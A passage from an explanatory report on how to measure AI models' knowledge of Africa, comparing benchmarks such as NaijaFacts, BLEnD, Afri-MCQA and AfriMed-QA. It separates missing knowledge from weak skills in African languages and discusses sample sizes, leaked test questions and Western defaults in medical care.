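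*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2025) combines 22 datasets in 64 African languages. On a cheaper version with seven tasks and 14 African languages, GPT-4o averaged 85.1 in English and 66.0 in the African languages, a gap of 19 points. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from 2024, averaged 80.6 and 43.5, a gap of 37 points. The paper's introduction gives larger gaps, of more than 25 and more than 40 points. On the MMLU questions alone, GPT-4o's gap was 25 points. Most of the other tasks test language skills, such as translating a sentence or identifying the topic of a text.

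Newer models still do better in English. Azime and colleagues ran the cheaper version of *AfroBench* on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 and found higher average scores in English than in the African languages, though Gemini 2.0 identified topics about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. On a professional translation of MMLU, five Claude models scored 65 to 90 per cent as high in Swahili as in English, and 46 to 79 per cent as high in Yoruba, according to Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page in October 2025. *AfrIFact* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 was about 5 points less accurate at checking health claims in ten African languages than in English.

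Scores given as a percentage of a model's English score can be misleading, because they include correct guesses. On four-option questions, a model that scored 85 per cent in English and only guessed in Yoruba would still reach 29 per cent of its English score. The late-2026 version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* still uses this measure for Claude Fable 5.2, now with *Global MMLU*.

A test of knowledge about Africa needs questions about Africa, not just questions translated into African languages. Translated tests such as AfriMMLU are good evidence about whether people can use a model in their own language, which matters a great deal. But a model that answered microeconomics questions as well in Wolof as in English might still be unable to explain how Ghana divides an estate. AfriMMLU would also give a low score to a model that could answer detailed questions about Senegalese law but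 read Wolof badly.

### How Thanksgiving reached Northern Nigeria

Questions written by local authors can still be a poor fit for the local culture. Uzor and colleagues found that *BLEnD* includes questions about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria and how people there celebrate Halloween, although the communities concerned celebrate neither holiday.

This is probably because of how Myung and colleagues built the test. At least two people from each place wrote questions about their own food, sports, family life, education, holidays and work. The researchers pooled the questions and removed duplicates and any that could apply to only one country. They turned the rest into templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?", and then automatically replaced "your country" with the name of each place. A holiday question could therefore make sense where its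 writer lived but be meaningless in Kano.

As a safeguard, the people supplying answers could mark a question as "not applicable to our culture", and one such response excluded it from the multiple-choice version. The short-answer scoring excluded questions that three or more people couldn't answer. This rule could miss ill-fitting questions, because someone in Kano who knows that nobody there keeps Thanksgiving might not choose "I don't know". Northern Nigerians did choose "I don't know" more than any other group, an average of 1.9 times per question, compared with 0.4 in South Korea. Ill-fitting questions may be part of the reason.

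A badly written question can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. For example, if the reference answer to the Thanksgiving question is a dish, a model that correctly says the holiday isn't celebrated gets no credit.

*BLEnD* still has value even if some of its questions are faulty. Across 16 models, the average short-answer score was 79.2 per cent for the United States in English, 21.2 per cent for Northern Nigeria in Hausa and 12.2 per cent for Ethiopia in Amharic. Even 50 faulty questions out of 500 could explain only 10 points of the 58-point difference between the United States and Northern Nigeria. A larger problem is that both the country and the language differ between these tests, so the scores can't show how much of the difference comes from missing knowledge.

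The questions also exposed errors that a translated exam couldn't. Reviewers judged 48 per cent of GPT-4's wrong answers about Ethiopia to be stereotypical. Most stereotypical answers in the test were about food or festivals, where the model offered something traditional that didn't fit the question.

### Settling the reference answers

Whoever writes a question needs to know both the place and the field, so a Ghanaian farmer is a poor choice to write about Ghanaian inheritance law. At least one other person, preferably from another part of the country, should answer each question without seeing the reference answer. Reviewers also need to be able to reject a question outright, and one rejection should be enough to have it re-examined. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that their five respondents sometimes came from the same locality, and that most of their language experts were academics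 proficient in English.

The question writer next chooses a source for the correct answer. For a statute, this is the text in force, including amendments, rather than a textbook or a news report. For national statistics, it is usually the official survey, which Afolabi and colleagues used for *NaijaFacts*. Custom is harder because there may be no written authority, and a published ethnography may be decades old or the work of an outsider. The people who practise the custom are then the best source. The question writer should record the source beside the question, with the section or page, so that someone else can check it.

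Sources and communities sometimes disagree. In *BLEnD*, the most popular answer to a question received an average of only 3.16 votes out of five. For short-answer questions, Myung and colleagues accepted any answer that a local person had given. For multiple-choice questions, they used the most popular answer and dropped the question if everyone had answered differently. Uzor and colleagues changed or removed questions that Igbo speakers couldn't agree on.

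Removing disputed questions makes grading easier, but it also removes the customs that vary most, which a model is likely to replace with a generalisation about all of Africa. It's often better to narrow the question. "Who receives the customary eighth in Ghana?" has no single answer, but the same question about a named community may have one. If the law and common practice differ, the question writer can ask separately what the statute provides and what families in a particular district usually do. If people in that district still disagree, the answer key can list several acceptable answers.

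Answers also go out of date. This is rarely a problem for translated exams, since only 2.4 per cent of the MMLU questions that Singh and colleagues reviewed depended on time, but it often affects tests of law, statistics and treatment guidelines. If Ghana's Parliament changes the intestacy shares, a test with "three-sixteenths" in its answer key will mark correct answers wrong. A question should therefore include a date, such as "under the law in force on 1 December 2026", and the author should record when someone last checked the source. Keeping the old answer on file also helps a grader tell an outdated rule from an invented one.

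### Guarding against leaked questions

Once a test is online, its questions and answers can end up in the next model's training data. The model may then recall the answer without being able to use the fact elsewhere. Ojo and colleagues point out that developers disclose too little about their training data for outsiders to tell whether a high score reflects general ability or exposure to the test.

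Leaked test questions can also distort comparisons between languages. MMLU has been public since 2020, and copies of its English questions are far more common than copies of its translations into African languages. If models memorised some of the English questions, the gap between their English and Wolof scores would be larger than the real difference in ability.

The usual protection is to publish some questions as examples and keep the rest private. If a model does much better on the published questions than on private ones of similar difficulty, the published ones were probably in its training data. But outsiders can't find mistakes in private questions, as they did with the Thanksgiving question. A reasonable compromise is to let independent local reviewers see the private set, and to publish it when a new one replaces it.

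New wording also helps. Uzor and colleagues wrote new questions for their Igbo test, though they accept that well-known proverbs may still appear in training data. For a statute, that kind of overlap is harmless, because a model is supposed to learn Ghana's intestacy law from public text. It is a problem only if the model has learned the test questions themselves.

### How many questions

A test contains only some of the questions its authors could have written, so part of any score is luck. The standard formula for the 95 per cent margin of error is

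margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a model with 90 per cent accuracy on 65 questions:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 65) = 0.073

The margin is about 7 percentage points either way, so the model's accuracy on all similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 83 to 97 per cent. With 1,000 questions:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.019

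The margin falls to about 2 points, for a range of 88 to 92 per cent. The formula is only approximate for small tests with scores near 100 per cent. The Wilson interval is more accurate and gives a range of about 80 to 95 per cent for the 65-question test.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. A margin of 3 points requires about 385 questions if a model's accuracy is 90 per cent and about 1,070 if it is 50 per cent, where chance affects the score most.

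These numbers apply to each score that a researcher wants to report, and tests often have too few questions per score. A set of 1,000 questions spread evenly over four fields and ten countries has only 25 on a topic such as Kenyan farming. At 50 per cent accuracy, the margin of error on those 25 is about 20 points. AfriMMLU has 100 questions per subject, so GPT-4o's 19 per cent in Wolof microeconomics has a margin of nearly 8 points. That score doesn't show that the model did worse than blind guessing, which would average 25 per cent.

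Comparing two models takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones. The researcher can ignore the questions that both got right or both got wrong, and count how many of the rest each model got right. If one model got 30 of these right and the other got 10, the difference is unlikely to be luck. Uzor and colleagues used McNemar's test, which works this way, to compare each model's answers in English and Igbo.

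The formula assumes that the questions are independent and the reference answers are correct. Ten questions about one section of one statute give less information than ten about different laws, because a model that has learned that section may get them all right. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, adding more questions written to the same standard will narrow the margin of error but won't correct the score.

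## Telling missing knowledge from weak language skills

When a model gives a wrong answer in Twi about Ghanaian inheritance, it may not know Ghana's law, or it may know the law but understand Twi poorly. The wrong answer can look the same in both cases, but fixing the first problem would require more training text about Ghanaian law, while fixing the second would require more training in Twi.

A researcher can tell missing knowledge from weak language skills by asking about two countries in two languages. For example, they can ask how English law and Ghanaian law each divide an estate, and put both questions in English and in Twi. The *knowledge effect* is the drop in a model's accuracy when it is asked about a less documented country in the same language. The *language effect* is the drop when the same question is asked in a less documented language. *BLEnD* covered only two of the four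 combinations, questions about the United States in English and questions about Northern Nigeria in Hausa.

### Changing only the country

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, changed the country but not the language. They asked 20 models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, for 11 World Bank statistics on about 200 countries, such as population, unemployment and access to electricity. They scored each answer by its relative error:

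error = |answer − true value| / (the larger of the two)

An answer of 30 per cent has an error of 0.25 if the true figure is 40 per cent. The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. In three-quarters of the models, Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest error of the seven world regions.

Every question was in English, so weak skills in African languages can't explain this difference. English-only questions also can't show how much worse a model would do if someone asked in Hausa, or which matters more to a Hausa speaker, missing knowledge or weak language skills. Moayeri and colleagues suspected that scarce training data caused the difference but did not confirm it.

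The same question can also be harder to answer for some countries than for others. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model asked what share of people have it can get Denmark right by guessing 100 per cent. The same guess would be badly wrong for Malawi.

Newer models still do worse on Africa. *ListQA* (2026), a test of questions whose answers are lists, found that models of every family and size it covered scored lowest on African and Asian content. Its questions come from Wikipedia, and about 78 per cent concern North America. The questions differ from one continent to the next, so some of the gap could come from harder questions on Africa and Asia.

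### Five languages and three countries

*NaijaFacts* varies both the country and the language. Native speakers and statistics experts at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, then translated them into English. Each question names its country. Every model answers all 100 questions in five languages for each of three countries, or 1,500 in total.

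Afolabi and colleagues averaged the scores of all eight models, in per cent:

| Language of the question | United States | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2 | 49.2 | 20.1 |
| Pidgin | 44.2 | 44.9 | 17.5 |
| Hausa | 35.1 | 35.2 | 15.1 |
| Igbo | 33.5 | 34.2 | 13.2 |
| Yoruba | 26.6 | 27.5 | 11.2 |

The first row shows the knowledge effect. In English, the British and American scores average 49.7 per cent, about 30 points above the Nigeria score of 20.1 per cent. The Nigeria column shows the language effect. The score falls about 9 points, from 20.1 per cent in English to 11.2 per cent in Yoruba, the language with the lowest scores.

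From these figures, Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge is more than three times as big a problem as language, but that ratio depends on which country's questions are used to measure the language effect. On the British and American questions, scores fall by 22 and 24 points when the language changes from English to Yoruba. A researcher who started with those questions in English and changed the language before the country would attribute about 23 points to language and only 16 to the country.

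Proportions give a steadier comparison:

Nigeria: (20.1 − 11.2) / 20.1 = 44 per cent

United Kingdom: (49.2 − 27.5) / 49.2 = 44 per cent

United States: (50.2 − 26.6) / 50.2 = 47 per cent

The models therefore lose a little under half of their correct answers when asked in Yoruba, whichever country the question is about. The loss in points is smaller for Nigeria only because the models had fewer correct answers to lose. Similarly, in all five languages, they lose between 57 and 61 per cent of their correct answers when asked about Nigeria instead of the other two countries. By this measure, the knowledge effect is still larger than the language effect, but by much less than three to one. The average loss across the four Nigerian languages is about 29 per cent, which makes the knowledge effect about twice as large.

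The two losses also combine almost exactly as if they were independent. In Yoruba, the models keep 54 per cent of their British and American score, and 54 per cent of 20.1 is 10.9, close to the actual 11.2. So the models gained almost nothing from being asked about a Nigerian subject in a Nigerian language. That isn't surprising for official statistics, which Nigeria publishes in English.

### What happens in individual models

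The averages combine models that handle Nigerian languages very differently. These are the scores on the Nigerian questions, in per cent:

| Model | English | Yoruba | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 24 | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 | 28 | 22 | 21% |
| Grok 4.6 | 29 | 19 | 34% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15 | 5 | 67% |
| Qwen3 235B | 18 | 5 | 72% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17 | 2 | 88% |
| N-ATLaS | 15 | 8 | 47% |
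| AfroLlama-V1 | 11 | 5 | 55% |

With 100 questions, a score near 28 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the order of the top three means little. The difference between them and the next three is much clearer, and it also appears on the British and American questions. On those questions, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 scored between 6 points lower and 3 points higher in the four Nigerian languages, on average, than in English. Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 gave about two-thirds fewer correct answers than in English.

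For the strongest models, then, language is now a fairly small problem on short factual questions in these four languages, but missing knowledge is still a large one. The same three models scored 66 to 79 per cent on the British and American questions in English, while no model scored above 31 per cent on the questions about Nigeria in any language. GPT-5.6 got that top score in Igbo, but it scored 28 per cent in English, and the difference is too small to suggest that Igbo helped.

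Developers adapted two small models, N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1, to African languages from Meta's Llama 3 8B. These models did no better than the large models on Nigerian facts, and they lost about as large a share of their correct answers in Yoruba. N-ATLaS's lowest score was 6 per cent, in Igbo, although its developers trained it on roughly 200,000 Igbo examples, as many as for Hausa or Yoruba.

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that adapting a model to Nigerian languages doesn't teach it facts about Nigeria. This is plausible, because instruction examples are a poor way to teach facts. But the two adapted models are 30 to 100 times smaller than the others. The test also can't show what the adaptation changed, because it didn't include the original Llama 3 8B. N-ATLaS did respectably in English, matching the far larger Kimi K2.5.

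### Answering in English and comparing two rich countries

Some models might know a fact and understand the question but struggle to write the answer in Yoruba. To check this, Afolabi and colleagues asked the Nigerian questions again in the four Nigerian languages and told the models to answer in English. Average accuracy rose by 1.9 points for Yoruba and 0.5 for Pidgin, and fell by 0.2 for Igbo and 0.9 for Hausa.

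So the difficulty wasn't in writing the answer, which is unsurprising because 89 of the 100 Nigerian answers are numbers. Models answered nearly twice as many Nigerian questions correctly in English as in Yoruba, which contradicts Afolabi and colleagues' further claim that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yoruba does not know the fact. For example, all eight models gave the age range of the women interviewed in a Nigerian survey when asked in English, but only four did when asked in Yoruba. The other four had the answer but either misread the question or failed to recall the answer from a Yoruba prompt.

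A researcher could separate those two possibilities by having the model translate each Yoruba question into English and asking a Yoruba speaker to check the translation. If the model translates a question correctly and answers it correctly in English but not in Yoruba, it has probably failed to transfer the fact from English to Yoruba. The experiment with invented facts, such as the Cultramive bicycle company, showed that transfer between languages can be weak.

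Comparing the United Kingdom with the United States provides another check. The web has far more text about the United States, but the average scores for the two countries are within about a point of each other in every language. The three American models did not consistently score higher for the United States either. Their American scores were 1 point higher, 8 points lower and 7 points higher than their British scores.

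Afolabi and colleagues infer from this that online prominence can't explain Nigeria's low score, but that goes too far. Accuracy rises steeply with the first repetitions of a fact and then levels off, so two very well-documented countries could easily get the same score even if a scarcity of text lowers Nigeria's. The comparison shows that extra documentation makes little difference once a country already has plenty. A country with a moderate amount of text online, such as Portugal or Malaysia, would make a better test.

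### All 54 African countries

Afolabi and colleagues extended the test to the whole continent with Claude Opus 5, in English only. A program fetched the statistical reference answers directly from the World Bank and the international Demographic and Health Surveys programme, so no model could invent them.

| Type of question | Number of questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 689 | 95.8% |
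| Politics | 642 | 97.7% |
| Statistics | 5,358 | 26.0% |

The overall score of 40.1 per cent mainly reflects the mix of questions, since four-fifths of them are statistical. With the same knowledge, Claude Opus 5 would have scored about 73 per cent on a test with equal numbers of each type. Anyone who quotes a single figure for what a model knows about Africa should therefore say what kinds of facts it covers.

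A model can evidently know a country's capital, leaders and landmarks but very few of its official figures. Nigeria is also unlikely to be a special case, since its score in the extension was 36.0 per cent, a little below the overall score.

But the extension can't measure a knowledge effect by itself, because it has no matching set for a Western country. Nobody knows what Claude Opus 5 would score on British figures from the same databases. Official sources also disagree. For example, the World Bank and national surveys give different fertility rates for some countries, so each indicator needed a single source. If a question didn't make that source clear, a model could give another official figure and get no credit.

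### Objections to the Nigerian result

The main weakness of the Nigerian set is that 81 of its 100 questions come from one publication, the *Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey 2024* (2025), by Nigeria's health ministry, its National Population Commission and the research firm ICF. A model whose training data lacked that report could fail most of the test, so the set measures knowledge of one survey much better than knowledge of Nigeria.

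The survey is also recent. Interviewers collected the data between December 2023 and May 2024, according to the World Bank. A shorter report, the *Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey 2023-24*, gave the main figures in October 2024, and the full report followed in October 2025. AfroLlama-V1, from 2024, and the July 2025 version of Qwen3 used in the test both predate the full report. Claude Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page, yet it got only 28 per cent right in English, so the publication date can't be the whole explanation. But other websites had only seven months before that date to repeat the full report's figures.

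Afolabi and colleagues reply that models did no better on older facts. They got 9.2 per cent of the questions about Nigeria's 2006 census right, against 8.6 per cent of those from the 2024 survey. But the census figure rests on three questions, which eight models answered in five languages, giving 11 correct answers out of 120. A single question about a well-known census fact could have changed the result greatly. The survey's 2018 edition would be a stronger test, because it covers many of the same indicators and has been public for years.

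The British and American questions may also be easier. Eight of the British questions and nine of the American ones come from an international programme on water and sanitation. Rich countries are often close to 100 per cent on such measures, which makes the answers easy to guess. An AI research assistant also found the British and American answers before the Nigerian team checked them, which could favour facts that are easy to find online. Even if models got every water and sanitation question right for the rich countries and wrong for Nigeria, those questions would account for only 8 or 9 of the 30 points.

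Claude Opus 5 graded every answer, including its own. If it favoured its own answers, its score would rise for all three countries, so this bias is unlikely to have caused the difference between them. If it read Yoruba badly, it could have exaggerated the language effect by rejecting correct Yoruba answers. But Yoruba scores rose by only 1.9 points when the answers were in English, which the judge could compare with the reference without knowing Yoruba. This suggests that misread answers explain little of the language effect.

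Models also have trouble with numbers about rich countries. *StatGPT*, an International Monetary Fund paper (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026), reports that general chatbots often give plausible but wrong official statistics. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested models on 14,782 questions about 526 American counties. Without web search, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 52.5 per cent of the non-numerical questions right and 12.8 per cent of the numerical ones, even though any number within 2 per cent of the true value counted as correct. Afolabi and colleagues quote slightly higher figures from *LocalBench* because theirs are for models that could search the web.

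The difficulty of numbers probably explains why models got only half of the British and American questions right. It doesn't explain the 30-point difference, because the questions about Nigeria cover much the same kinds of numbers. This difficulty is a bigger problem for the 54-country result, which only compares African statistics with much easier African facts.

### What a wrong number leaves unknown

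Afolabi and colleagues describe most of the Nigerian facts that the models miss as absent in every language. Testing the models' answers can't establish that, because the models may have stored some of these facts but recalled them poorly.

A model can also contain approximate information about a statistic without containing its exact value. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, gave open models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They recorded the model's internal values at the last word (its *hidden states*) and trained a simple linear formula to estimate the statistic from them. They tested the formula on places left out of its training and compared its estimates with the figures the model wrote.

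The two methods did about equally well on common statistics such as population. On rarer ones, such as the share of mortgages in arrears, the formula ranked places much more accurately, while the written answers clustered around a few values. So the models had information about these places that was missing from their answers. The formula didn't recover exact values either, though, and fitting it took a few dozen correct examples. Buckmann and colleagues used data from the United States, Britain, Germany and the European Union, so their result is only a reason to check whether the same is true for places in Africa.

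A model that knows roughly the right number can score very differently depending on the scoring rule. According to The Guardian (Nigeria), the country's fertility rate fell from 5.3 children per woman in 2018 to 4.8 in 2024. A model that gives the old figure for 2024 scores zero under a strict right-or-wrong rule. By the *WorldBench* formula, its error is |5.3 − 4.8| / 5.3, or 0.09, which is far lower than the average error for any region on that test. The strict rule suits users who need the exact figure, but relative error is more useful to researchers who want to know whether the model has learned anything about the country at all. Reporting both would take little extra work.

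### Are the numbers trapped in PDF tables?

Afolabi and colleagues suggest that models fail to learn Nigeria's public statistics because the numbers appear in tables in PDF reports, while training text is mostly ordinary prose. They did not test this hypothesis.

The history of training data gives it some support. Hugging Face built its FineWeb collections from ordinary web pages and, according to its *FinePDFs* (2025), turned to PDFs only after it had nearly exhausted those pages. Common Crawl also used to cut PDFs off at 1 megabyte and later raised the limit to 5, according to the PDF Association. The full Nigerian survey report is about 23 megabytes and the shorter one about 4.3, so a model trained only on Common Crawl's PDFs would have missed most of the full report under either limit. But developers can also download such reports directly, and nobody outside the companies knows whether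 they did.

Other evidence fits this explanation less well. Newspapers printed some of the survey's main results in ordinary sentences, including the fertility rate and the deaths of children under five. The statistics for the 54 countries are available from online databases, yet Claude Opus 5 got only 26 per cent of them right. British and American agencies also publish plenty of tables. If the format matters, it may be because journalists, teachers and encyclopedia editors copy far more British and American figures than African ones from tables into prose.

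A researcher could check this by dividing the survey's figures into those that newspapers repeated and those that appear only in the report's tables, then comparing a model's accuracy on the two groups. Headline figures may be easier to guess, so the same comparison for Britain would help as a control. A more direct test would train two copies of a small model on the same Nigerian figures, presented in tables to one and in sentences to the other. The answer would affect which fix to choose, because Afolabi and colleagues expect searching official tables to work better than more pre-training.

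### When language seems to be the larger problem

Research on everyday culture seems to reach the opposite conclusion. *Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) found that weak language skills were the main limitation. The test has about 7,500 question-answer pairs in 15 African languages from 12 countries. Native speakers living in those countries chose pictures of local life and wrote a question with four possible answers about each one, in both English and their own language. The models also received the name of the country each picture came from.

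To measure language skills separately, Tonja and colleagues used two tests with little African content. One was AfriMMLU, the translated exam. In the other, AfriXNLI, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models scored 13 to 47 points lower in African languages than in English on AfriXNLI, but only 2 to 20 points lower on the cultural questions. Tonja and colleagues call the first range a gap in language understanding and the second a gap in cultural knowledge, and conclude that language is the larger problem.

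But both ranges reflect the effect of language, since the question stays the same and only its language changes. They don't measure how much less the models know about African culture than about any other. The test would need similar picture questions about a well-documented country to measure that.

Guessing also distorts the comparison. Qwen 2.5-Omni 7B, a small open model, scored 81 per cent on AfriXNLI in English, so it could lose almost 48 points before reaching the guessing rate of 33 per cent. On the cultural questions it scored just under 50 per cent in English, with a guessing rate of 25 per cent, so it could lose only about 25. A fairer measure is the share of each model's score above the guessing rate that disappears when the language changes:

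| Model | Cultural questions, English | Cultural questions, African languages | Share lost, cultural questions | Share lost, AfriMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.7% | 76.3% | 4% | 15% |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 55.2% | 41.5% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3n 2B | 51.5% | 40.3% | 42% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5-Omni 7B | 49.8% | 31.3% | 75% | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5-Omni 3B | 50.7% | 31.0% | 77% | 76% |

Changing the language hurt the two Qwen models about equally on the cultural questions and the translated exam. The other three models lost a smaller share of their score on the cultural questions than on the exam, possibly because the pictures in the cultural questions are just as clear when the text is in Kikuyu.

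These results on language agree well with *NaijaFacts*. Strong models do almost as well in African languages as in English, while weaker ones lose most of what they could answer in English. Tonja and colleagues tested mainly small models, which may explain why language looked like the main problem. Small models had even more trouble with spoken questions. The Qwen models correctly identified which of the 15 languages was being spoken only 2 to 4 per cent of the time, so their wrong answers to spoken questions don't show whether they lack the knowledge.

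The effect of language also depends on the subject. Afolabi and colleagues argue that the web covers everyday culture well, so models have cultural knowledge that weak language skills can keep them from using. By their account, models know so few Nigerian statistics that their scores have little room to fall. This explains why the language effect on Nigerian statistics looks small in percentage points. The claim that models know African culture is less convincing. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to write its own answers instead of choosing from four options, its score in English fell from 78 to 38 per cent. The smaller models scored between 9 and 24 per cent.

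Some of those failures may have come from misreading the picture, and a few from mistakes by GPT-4o mini, which judged the answers. Weak skills in African languages can't explain any of them, because the questions and answers were in English. Scores on the cultural questions were only weakly related to scores on the two language tests, and Tonja and colleagues accept that missing cultural and visual knowledge may matter too. A small model asked about a Kenyan custom in Kikuyu may therefore need better Kikuyu before anyone can find out what it knows, while a stronger model is more likely to understand the question but not know the custom.

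## Testing medical knowledge against African exams and guidelines

Most medical facts are the same in every country, so a model can answer much of an African medical exam without knowing anything about Africa. The few that vary include which vaccines a baby gets and which illness a nurse suspects first. A score that combines both kinds of fact is poor evidence of how well a model knows local care.

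### Why correct care varies

Kenya's national immunisation schedule calls for healthy newborns to get BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine, and a first dose of oral polio vaccine at birth. The American schedule includes neither. American doctors don't give BCG routinely because tuberculosis is rare in the United States and the vaccine can cause false positives in later skin tests, and they switched from oral to injected polio vaccine in 2000. If a model used the American schedule to answer a question about a baby born in Kisumu, in western Kenya, its answer would be correct for the United States but would leave the baby unprotected against severe childhood tuberculosis.

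Correct care also depends on how common each disease is. For *IyàwóBench*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to generate 200 fictional patients with fever, based on records from 19 primary health centres in Oyo State, Nigeria. Of these patients, 82 have malaria, whereas very few patients with fever in Ohio have it.

Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) point out in *AfriMed-QA* that African cancer patients typically seek care much later than patients in Western countries, which changes the treatment they need at the first visit. Clinics differ in their drugs and diagnostic equipment, and some patients take herbal remedies. The right age for a vaccine can also vary, and Olatunji and colleagues give the example of communities that vaccinate children against HPV earlier or later because the children are hard to reach.

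Guidelines differ between rich countries too. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compares how doctors decide who needs osteoporosis treatment. The American guideline combines bone density with a risk calculator that has about ten variables, while German-speaking countries use a calculator with more than 50.

People who write tests and training data can accidentally build one country's medical practice into them. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) asked four clinicians to review their instructions for generating medical training questions. The clinicians removed US-centric wording and narrowed a rule against "outdated" treatments. The original rule could have been counterproductive for clinics with few resources.

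Reference answers can also contain Western defaults. Bui and colleagues describe a study that used the scoring criteria of HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, to evaluate a health chatbot for women in India. The criteria penalised dietary advice suited to India because it didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States.

### African exam questions

Some medical tests for African users are translations. *HealMed* (2026), for example, includes medical questions translated into Swahili and Zulu. Olatunji and colleagues instead collected new questions in English for AfriMed-QA, and told contributors to use only African sources and to avoid American exam preparation material. The dataset has 15,275 questions from 621 contributors at more than 60 medical schools. About 10,000 are questions that a patient might ask, 4,039 are multiple choice and 1,236 need a short written answer.

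The contributors came from 16 countries, three of them outside Africa (the Philippines, the United States and Australia). Nigeria supplied half of all the questions. The main scores come from 3,910 multiple-choice questions. Experts in only five countries supplied these, and three-quarters came from Ghana and Nigeria.

Of the 30 models Olatunji and colleagues tested, GPT-4o scored highest, at 79.3 per cent, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 77.7 per cent. Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters scored between 40 and 60 per cent, which matters for clinics that need a model small enough to run without a reliable internet connection. A Google Research article also called *AfriMed-QA* (Asiedu, 2025) dates the experiments to May 2025, when the leading models were already about a year old.

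In the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 88 per cent on AfriMed-QA, the larger Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 76, and MedGemma 27B, Google's open medical model, scored 72. All the report's AfriMed-QA scores are multiples of four, which suggests a test of only about 25 questions. If so, the two Gemini models differed by three questions, and the margin of error is about 13 points for Flash and 17 for Pro. These results can't show whether newer models have overtaken GPT-4o.

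AfriMed-QA is also becoming less useful as a test because developers now train on it. Asiedu reports that MedGemma was trained partly on it, and Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues included it in their training data.

### Does the nine-point drop show Western bias?

GPT-4o scored 88.1 per cent on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, which was 8.86 points higher than on the African expert questions. Olatunji and colleagues suggest that drops like this may reflect bias from the models' training data. But nobody matched the two sets of questions for difficulty, so the African questions may be harder.

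GPT-4o's drop is also unusually large. Of the 29 models with scores on both exams, only one lost more, and the average loss was 2.1 points. Eight models did better on the African exam, including OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model, which scored 8 points higher.

The number of options may explain much of that average. In the 3,000 AfriMed-QA questions for which Olatunji and colleagues list the number of options, 2,718 have five and most of the rest have four. The guessing rate is therefore about 21 per cent, compared with 25 per cent on MedQA, which they list as having four options. A model that scores 60 per cent on MedQA can answer this share of the questions without guessing:

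k = (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.467

On an equally hard exam with a guessing rate of 21 per cent, its expected score would be

0.467 + 0.533 × 0.21 = 0.579

So the model would lose about 2 points even if its knowledge of African medicine were just as good. For GPT-4o, which guesses less, the same calculation accounts for only 0.6 of the 8.9 points lost.

Some MedQA questions may have leaked into GPT-4o's training data, which would raise its American score and explain part of the remaining gap. MedQA had been public for years when OpenAI trained GPT-4o, while the AfriMed-QA questions were new. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues describe such leaks as widespread in medical benchmarks.

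GPT-4o's scores also differ a lot between African countries:

| Source of the expert questions | Number of questions | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 562 | 87% |
| Malawi | 347 | 85% |
| Ghana | 1,495 | 82% |
| Nigeria | 1,452 | 73% |
| South Africa | 54 | 70% |

GPT-4o did almost as well on the Kenyan questions as on the American exam. It did worst on the South African ones, although South Africa is probably the best documented of the five countries. All 54 South African questions are about paediatrics, which the models generally found hard. The margin of error for that score is about 12 points. Paediatrics and pathology, another hard subject, make up 36 per cent of the Nigerian questions and 4 per cent of the Kenyan ones. The mix of subjects probably doesn't fully explain the differences in scores, because Kenya has a larger share of obstetrics questions, which the models also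 found hard.

Models did relatively well on questions that mention African places, although those questions might be expected to be harder if missing knowledge of Africa caused the drop. This isn't good evidence that models know African medicine, because trainees contributed most of these questions and may have written easier ones than the experts did.

The clinicians' ratings of the models' multiple-choice answers allow a better comparison, because the clinicians also rated how much African expertise each question required. Of the 1,884 ratings of GPT-4o's answers, only 370, or about a fifth, were for questions that the clinician thought required any. By this measure, GPT-4o did no worse on those questions, with an average correctness rating of 4.76 out of 5, compared with 4.72 overall.

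AfriMed-QA therefore mostly tests general medicine as African medical schools examine it. Testing this is useful, but the nine-point drop is weak evidence of Western bias.

A better design would match questions by country, as *NaijaFacts* did for statistics. A doctor could write the newborn's case twice, set once in Kisumu and once in Ohio. Both versions would offer the same options, including one that is correct in Kenya and another that is correct in the United States. A model that chose the American schedule for both babies would show a Western default, while one that got both wrong would probably be weak on vaccines in general.

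The test would also need pairs of cases in which the correct answer is the same in both countries, such as how a drug works. These would show whether the word "Kisumu" lowers accuracy by itself. The knowledge effect would then be

(US score − Kenyan score, where the answer varies) − (US score − Kenyan score, where it doesn't)

If the scores were 90 and 70 per cent on the cases that vary, and 92 and 90 per cent on the others, the knowledge effect would be 20 − 2 = 18 percentage points.

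### What the raters were asked

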